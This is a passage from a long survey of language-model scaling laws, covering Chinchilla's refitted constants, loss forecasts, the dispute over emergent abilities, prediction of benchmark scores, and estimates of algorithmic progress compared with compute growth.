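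Researchers therefore used to compare models on a few standard texts, such as newspaper articles from Penn Treebank and Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. The best perplexity on each text served as a historical record, like the best error rate on ImageNet. These records became harder to interpret once developers trained models on large parts of the web. On WikiText-103, Chinchilla had a perplexity of 7.16 and DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 7.75, a difference of 0.08 nats. But Hoffmann and colleagues advise caution, because Chinchilla trained on over four times as much text and may have seen more of the test material.

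Even without such leaks, a model whose training data resembles the test text has an advantage. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, therefore used question sets, rather than loss on a fixed text, to compare models trained on data collections from different years.

### The scaling laws

The clearest evidence about loss comes from experiments that train many models the same way, on the same kind of text, and vary only the scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did this with transformers, the standard design for language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and learned from up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. Loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were plentiful.

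| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss when the input doubles | Increase needed to halve the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | About 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | About 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | About 1,000,000-fold |

These exponents are small. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to the range over which it held, which lets developers use models trained with little compute to predict how one trained with much more will perform. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

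Kaplan's formulas have no floor, so they would eventually bring the loss down to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten before then, but saw no sign of it in their data. Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text.

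The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original paper's charts and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann, as published | Hoffmann, before rounding | Besiroglu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
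| *B* | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

One mistake was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the third term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The other, which Hoffmann's team later confirmed, was that the fitting software stopped too early, making the results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

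The original fit also implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the two other methods in Hoffmann's paper. The practical advice to use about 20 therefore still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it also holds when the analysis changes.

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 nats. For Gopher, which used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, it gives 1.82 + 0.05 + 0.13, or 2.00. Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss slightly, but its smaller training set raises it by more.

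By this estimate, only 0.16 nats of Chinchilla's loss is reducible. Hoffmann's unrounded constants give 0.23 nats, mostly because they imply a lower irreducible loss. The irreducible loss is hard to estimate because no experiment comes close to it.

### From compute to the calendar

Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget *C* has to trade parameters against tokens. The loss is lowest when α*A*/*N*^α equals β*B*/*D*^β. The two reducible terms then shrink in proportion as the budget grows, and the reducible loss follows a single power law:

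*L* − *E* = *K* × *C*^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β).

Here *K* is a constant. With Hoffmann's published exponents, γ is 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or about 0.15. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ), or about 90, times as much compute. With the corrected exponents, γ is 0.18 and the factor is about 49.

The step from a power law in compute to exponential decay over time is the same as in the first section. If compute grows by a factor *g* every year, the reducible loss after *t* years is

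*L*(*t*) − *E* = (*L*(0) − *E*) × *g*^(−γ*t*),

so it halves every ln 2/(γ ln *g*) years. Epoch AI's growth rates were 4.4 a year for notable models and 5 for the leading language models.

| Yearly growth in compute | Halving time, published exponents | Halving time, corrected exponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-fold | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 4.5-fold | 3.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 2-fold | 6.5 years | 5.6 years |
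| None | Never | Never |

The exponential therefore comes from the growth in compute. Experiments support the view that loss follows a power law, rather than an exponential, in model size and the amount of data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the best exponential fits had an average squared error about 11 times that of power laws for model size and 24 times for the amount of data. The recent growth in compute may be hard to sustain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports one judgement that tenfold growth a year is unrealistic and that even fivefold is ambitious.

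On an ordinary plot, this exponential would look like a plateau. Halving the reducible part of Chinchilla's 1.97-nat loss lowers the total by 4%, to 1.90, and halving it again lowers the total by only 2%, to 1.86. The exponential is visible only after subtracting the floor, so an error in the floor changes the apparent shape of the curve.

### Forecasts that came true

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known successful forecast of a language model's loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report calls the prediction highly accurate and shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI withheld the model's size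 and training compute.

Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, has tested a loss forecast in a way that outsiders can check. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model before training it. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and was based on smaller runs that used about 300 times less compute than the large one.

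The formula alone did not produce this accuracy. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for seven of Marin's larger runs. The team's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain fit of Hoffmann's formula to the smaller runs was off by 0.149. The formula's error is nearly as large as the whole reducible loss in the Chinchilla example, though the test texts differ. A method that learned to correct the formula's errors was off by only 0.009 nats on average, but by 0.032 on the largest run.

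### Forecasts that failed

The most expensive error concerned how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of data as *C*^0.27, where *C* is compute. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this meant that a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Laboratories roughly followed this advice when they built GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG, training each on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should instead grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute.

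"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared its rule for choosing model size with Kaplan's, using a fixed budget of 10^21 operations. Kaplan's rule gave a model with about 4.7 billion parameters, and the paper's own rule gave one with about 2.8 billion. The smaller model was trained on more text and finished with the lower loss. Kaplan's prediction that loss would fall with compute still broadly held, but developers who followed his rule got less from their compute than they could have.

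Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step and should shrink towards the end of training. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for all models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than a shorter run with a suitable schedule would have reached. Most of Kaplan's models were also small. Porian and colleagues later traced the disagreement to differences in how the two teams counted parameters, raised the learning rate at the start of training and tuned models of different sizes, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

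Lourie's own experiments point mainly to tuning. The experiments fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. With only four combinations of settings tried at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so a badly tuned set of small models can give the wrong slope. The method of counting parameters made little difference, which casts some doubt on that part of the earlier explanation.

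Hoffmann's formula assumes that almost every token is new, so it can't be used to calculate how much repeated data helps. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that enlarging a model without adding data brings diminishing returns. In the corrected formula, halving the reducible loss takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the tokens. By one of Hoffmann's estimates, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. If developers had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and further passes over them added nothing, the loss could never fall below 1.89 nats, however large the model. In practice, further passes do help somewhat.

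A fitted scaling law can also change with the range of model sizes used to fit it. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results separately, they got three different slopes. They took this as a sign that they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large budgets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model.

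A single set of results can support very different extrapolations. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, fitted Hoffmann's formula to each in the standard way, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the predicted dates for reaching that loss differ by 1.8 to 3.3 years. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) explains why this happens with small pilot runs. Over a narrow range, the terms of the formula look so similar that a little noise can shift the fit from one to another.

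This is compatible with Marin's success, because the curve is so flat that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. Near Chinchilla's position on the corrected curve, lowering the loss by 0.01 nats takes about 45% more compute. A forecast of the next model's loss can therefore be very accurate, while a forecast from the same curve of when models will reach a much lower loss is off by years.

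### Do the laws still hold for the largest models?

Outsiders can't test this properly because they would need to know both the loss and the training compute of the leading models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a company research update, compares its models only with openly released ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and NVIDIA. The base models behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, which have had pretraining but no later training, are not openly available. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that Hoffmann's formula is still the basis for applying scaling laws to pretraining, so developers evidently still find it useful.

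In November 2026 OpenAI published an unusually long record of loss, covering 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites the record as evidence that pretraining is still improving models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to it. In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

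Raschka is right that there is no plateau on this text, but the record doesn't test the scaling laws. If compute grows steadily, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by fewer nats each year as it approaches the floor. A sevenfold acceleration means something else changed. Compute may have grown faster, the methods may have improved, or the newer models may have trained on more code like OpenAI's. A plot of loss against date can't separate these causes. It also can't show whether the earlier, slower decline was exponential, since a short stretch of exponential decay is hard to tell from a straight line.

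### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws, which people usually cite as good news, show poor returns. On Kaplan's curve, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the required compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call such a problem tractable. This is hard to see in the famous charts, he says, because both axes are logarithmic and the vertical one covers a much smaller range. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor.

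The million-fold figure overstates how hard it is to reduce avoidable error, because it comes from a formula without a floor and so counts the unpredictability of text as model error. In the corrected formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, but 49 times the compute would halve the reducible part. Ord also points out that Hoffmann's curve of loss against compute bends away from a power law, and he sees that as a sign of even worse returns. A floor would produce such a bend even if the reducible loss kept following a power law. Ord's main point still holds, though, because 49 times the compute is a large increase for halving the reducible loss.

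A more basic objection is that users pay for what a model can do, not for lower loss, and a small change in loss may matter a great deal to them. Loss is an average per token, so small differences build up over a long text. A model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower gives a typical 100-token passage about 22,000 times the probability. A percentage change in loss is therefore a poor guide to how much has changed, although the higher probability doesn't show that the model is more useful.

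Ord accepts that the value of AI may grow much faster than the usual measures of quality. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), the commenter Ben West pointed to charts showing that OpenAI's compute and revenue both tripled every year. If extra compute causes a proportional increase in revenue, the returns are not poor. Ord replied that this would require revenue to rise almost exactly in proportion to compute, which would be a remarkable coincidence in such a messy market. He thought it more likely that revenue was paying for the compute. The charts don't show which one drives the other, so they don't establish that the value keeps up with the cost.

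Another reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, accepts the poor returns but expects fast progress. It estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 a year and better hardware by 1.4. Together, these would increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years, even if investment grew only as fast as the economy. If those rates lasted and the gains counted fully as compute, the reducible loss would still halve about every 2.7 years.

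Ord is neutral on whether the scaling laws will continue to hold. In February 2026 he forecast that adding compute to pretraining was becoming a less effective way to get more useful models, partly because high-quality text is running out. OpenAI's record shows loss falling faster from that month, which is some evidence against a general slowdown in pretraining. It doesn't refute Ord's narrower claim, because the improvement may have come from better methods or data instead of more compute.

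## Does lower loss tell us what a model will be able to do?

Lower pretraining loss usually goes with higher test scores. For models trained on the same data, loss has very closely predicted the average score on a set of fairly easy tasks, but forecasts for single tasks have often been far off. The relationship has also weakened since 2024, because developers now get much of their improvement from training and reasoning after pretraining.

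### How a smooth curve produces a jump

Suppose a task takes ten steps and any mistake makes the result wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task correctly with probability *p*^10. The table compares this with the loss per step, −ln *p*.

| Success on each step | Loss per step (nats) | Success on the whole task |
| --- | --- | --- |
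| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 5.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 19.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.9% |

The loss falls by a similar amount from each row to the next, between 0.05 and 0.07 nats. But moving from the 0.70 row to the 0.75 row adds only 3 points to the success rate, while moving from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25. On a plot of success rates, the skill would seem to appear suddenly, even though the model had improved steadily.

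Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with *p* = 0.5 completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so both it and a much worse model would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of sudden jumps in performance as models grew. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. The list also includes MMLU, on which only the largest GPT-3 model had scored clearly better than guessing.

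In one of their cases, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers mistakenly suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without a change to that design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. They gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems and scored the same answers in two ways. The share of fully correct answers jumped with model size. They also counted how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, which gives partial credit, and that number fell smoothly. When they used more test problems, they found that even the small models were right more often than chance.

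They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there. One requires an exact match with the official answer, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable option is correct. This concentration is meaningful because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule, although they knew of no reported cases in such networks.

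Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was falling while their accuracy was still near chance. But they could not use the loss to predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

Schaeffer's team showed that a sudden jump in a score does not prove a sudden jump in the model's ability. Their result is less helpful to someone who needs the right sum, since an answer with four of five digits correct is still wrong. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei still stressed that emergent abilities are hard to predict from smaller models' scaling curves.

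Finer measurement can sometimes give early warning of a new ability. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports how often models of different sizes solved a hard problem from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. Models with up to 200 million parameters never solved it. A model with 500 million solved it about once in 1,600 attempts, one with 900 million about once in 530, and one with 1.5 billion about once in 120. With only one attempt each, all of them would probably have failed.

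### Jumps that remain

Some jumps remain under a different scoring rule. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, two sets of mathematical word problems and a Chinese exam test), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then rose.

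The probability that the models gave to the correct answer on MMLU showed the same threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. The evidence from the Brier score, a continuous measure based on squared error, is less clear. It improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues point out that it can improve without real progress on the task. The 2.2 threshold is specific to their data and tokens, and they could find it only by training models that crossed it.

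Chance in training is another source of jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seed.

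Zhao and colleagues saw the same split on MMLU after resetting the last layer of a model with 500 million parameters and retraining it with 80 seeds. Some versions scored near zero because they could not give an answer in the required form, and others scored 25% or more. The split remained when the researchers measured loss. All versions of a model three times as large did about as well as guessing or better. The experiment did not repeat all of pretraining, so it is uncertain how much the seed matters for a leading model, and a laboratory that trains only one such model could not find out.

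Some tasks may also be impossible for models below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that transformers cannot solve without a certain number of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps, and the evidence supports this.

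### Forecasting GPT-4's programming scores

OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's HumanEval results before the model finished training, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It fitted a power law to the average of −ln(pass rate). This scale is sensible because on the ten-step task, −ln(*p*^10) is ten times the loss per step. If the loss per step follows a power law, −ln(*p*^10) does too, and the apparent jump disappears on this scale.

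OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method needs problems that even the small models sometimes solve, so it can't predict an ability that those models lack entirely. Extrapolation also failed on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

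### Averages and single tasks

Owen's work from 2024 predicts benchmark scores directly from training compute, using models from many developers. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, point out that such models also differ in design and training data. They therefore trained 104 models themselves, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They first predicted loss from compute and then error from loss, using the formula

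Error = *a* − *k* × e^(−*bL*),

where *L* is the loss and *a*, *k* and *b* are constants. As the loss falls, the average error falls faster and faster.

The table shows how far the forecasts for the largest models were from the actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate. Making the forecasts took about a twentieth of the compute needed to train one of those models.

| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (science) | LAMBADA (missing words) | OpenBookQA (science) | HellaSwag (everyday events) |
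| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

An 80% miss could mean predicting an error rate of 54% when the true rate is 30%. Predictions of the averages are far more accurate, probably because misses on different tasks partly cancel out.

Even the averages are less reliable than they look. When Gadre and colleagues left one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the prediction error grew from 0.05% to 10.6%. They also chose the 17 tasks from 46 because small models already did clearly better than chance on them. That excluded MMLU, where most of their models scored near chance.

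*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. A good forecast of the average is therefore little help in predicting the score on any one task. Many of the 46 tasks were too hard for models of this size, so the share of unpredictable tasks could be different for larger models.

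The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve faster than the C4 models when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but slower when it was measured on computer code. In later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on the narrower claim that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if their designs and tokenizers differ. Rival laboratories rarely train their models on the same data.

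### Why exam scores are hard to predict

Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the right answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong option 0.10. A larger model gives the same two options 0.30 and 0.40. The larger model has a lower loss on the question, but it chooses the wrong answer.

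Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in five families of models in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. They calculated how closely the probability that models assigned to the right answer followed training compute on a set of hard science questions. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer's probability only with those of the other answer choices. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

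Averaging loss over tokens also loses information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network that predicts task scores from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were 44% better than those of logistic curves based on average loss.

### Predicting from compute or the calendar

Developers rarely publish a leading model's loss, so forecasters often use other inputs. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers or a single number summarising several benchmarks. The table gives the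 typical prediction error (root mean square) for the best models.

| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through users' votes | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through a summary of benchmarks | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date did better in both two-step methods, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training techniques. But there are so few leading models that the smaller differences may be noise.

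Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and users' votes to forecast that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. They warned that the forecast might be too low because their method ignored gains from longer reasoning. It was instead about six points too high, judging by the best score of 80.9% in AI Digest's survey of 2025.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score developers can reach with a given pretraining budget. They compared about 7,000 versions of models, including many with further training, on six benchmarks. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, modeling it as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 operations, the estimate was 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on the hardest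 MATH problems.

The boundary was fitted to one period's models and checked on the next period's. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because a share of 96% means that twice as many models as expected beat the boundary. Most of the periods were also only three months long, and the checks covered only amounts of compute already in the data. A further test on models released up to March 2026 is more convincing, because the old boundaries mostly held.

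Mathematics was the main exception. New models kept beating the boundary on the hardest MATH problems, mostly at the high-compute end. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% over the period their data covers, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training models of the same size on more text may account for part of both increases.

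### What pretraining loss leaves out

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that uses people's judgements to steer a model's answers. Since o1 in 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. A model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

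Pretraining loss can't reflect these gains because it is measured before this training begins. Two models with the same pretraining can differ greatly in mathematical ability. Zhang and colleagues found that models straight from pretraining were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on the hardest MATH problems. Loss will therefore probably remain a better guide to knowledge than to mathematical reasoning.

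Loss predicts scores even less well when a model can reason for longer before answering, because the extra reasoning can raise its score without changing the model. On the ten-step task, a model that gets 90% of steps right succeeds 35% of the time. If it checks its work and corrects half its mistakes, it gets 95% of steps right and succeeds 60% of the time.

The effect can be much larger in practice. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a model's accuracy on AIME competition problems under six limits on the length of its reasoning. Accuracy rose from 0% at the tightest limit to 78% at the loosest. Reinforcement learning with a limit of about 4,000 tokens raised the same model's accuracy at the tightest limit to 17% but lowered it at the loosest to 48%.

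Longer reasoning doesn't raise scores on every benchmark. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found no measurable gain from reasoning beyond 256 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, or on MATH-500. To predict a reasoning model's score on harder problems, a forecaster would need to know both how the model was trained and how many tokens it can use to reason.

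## How much of the improvement came from growing inputs?

Growing inputs probably account for more than half of the improvement in language models. Training compute for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and most studies attribute most of the improvement to larger models and training sets. Better methods and data have also reduced the compute needed for a given result, by a factor of nearly three each year on the best-known estimate. But some of that reduction may appear only because compute keeps growing, so the trends could be more fragile than they look.

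### Three causes behind one curve

A curve of scores by date mixes more compute, more data and better algorithms, which have mostly risen together.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest training run on its list of key findings, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). The increase from AlexNet to Grok 4 is about a billionfold over 13 years, which also averages about fivefold a year.

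Algorithmic progress adds to this growth. A method that needs half the compute for the same result doubles a developer's effective compute.

### Retraining to a fixed accuracy

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new networks to the same target. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used public code to train well-known image networks and recorded when each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the operations per pass. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same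 period.

The 44-fold figure depends on details of the setup. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. A smoother learning-rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

The choice of accuracy target matters even more. Early networks could reach an easy target with extra compute but might never reach a hard one, so methods seem to improve faster when the target is harder. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88%.

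### Fitting a model to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided a single target by fitting a formula to published ImageNet results. It treats top-1 accuracy as the product of two S-curves, one rising with compute and the other with the number of training pictures. Both can also rise with the calendar year while the inputs stay fixed, and the analysis credits that rise to better algorithms. A network's position on the compute curve is

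α₁ + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

where α₁ is a constant. Each year that passes adds 0.159, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Waiting 0.107/0.159 years, about eight months, therefore helps as much as doubling the compute. Averaging over many resampled versions of the data gives their headline figure of about nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to more than 200 results on WikiText and Penn Treebank from 2012 to 2023. It uses Hoffmann's formula for loss but lets the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens grow exponentially over time. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

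The preprint and the published paper both give an estimate of about eight months, but the published paper has a wider range of uncertainty. The preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months comes from one preferred version of the formula. For the published paper, Ho and colleagues pooled estimates from many versions, which gave a median of 7.5 months and a range of 1.7 to 22.5. (They call this a 90% interval in the abstract and a 95% interval in the main text.) They had also updated their data, according to Ho's later essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The wider range is the better guide, because several versions of the formula fitted the data about equally well.

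### Dividing the credit

Both studies divide the credit for an improvement using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Suppose an old system scores 60%. More compute alone would raise its score to 70%, a better algorithm alone to 65%, and both together to 85%. If compute is added first, it adds 10 points and the algorithm then adds 15. If the algorithm is added first, it adds 5 points and compute then adds 20. The Shapley value is each cause's average over the possible orders, which is 15 points for compute and 10 for the algorithm. With three causes, there are six orders to average.

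| Comparison | Better algorithms | More compute or larger models | More data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 (images) | 65% | 35% | |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L (images) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM (language) | 44% | 17% | 40% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 (language) | 7% | 63% | 30% |

In both fields, the share due to algorithms was much smaller in the later comparison. New methods therefore accounted for a larger share of progress in the fast years of the ImageNet contest than they did later. Ho and colleagues describe their shares as illustrative. Their formula doesn't separate better algorithms from cleaner training text, so the first column includes both.

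"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed nearly three fifths of the combined growth. But the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation from the fitted rate, and the paper's data include no directly observed gain of even 10,000-fold.

More recent exam scores are also evidence that improvement came from compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how the log-odds of a score depend on training compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the earliest period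 and 88% in the latest (OpenAI's GPT-4.5).

Those shares may be too high. In the study's data, the compute used to train the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold in less than two and a half years. At the fivefold annual growth reported by Epoch AI, it would have risen less than 50-fold. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and if the study overestimates that figure, it also attributes too much of the improvement to compute.

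### Do the savings depend on scale?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a steady stream of inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, undid improvements such as newer optimisers and better ways of encoding word order one at a time, and measured how much more compute a model needed to reach the same loss.

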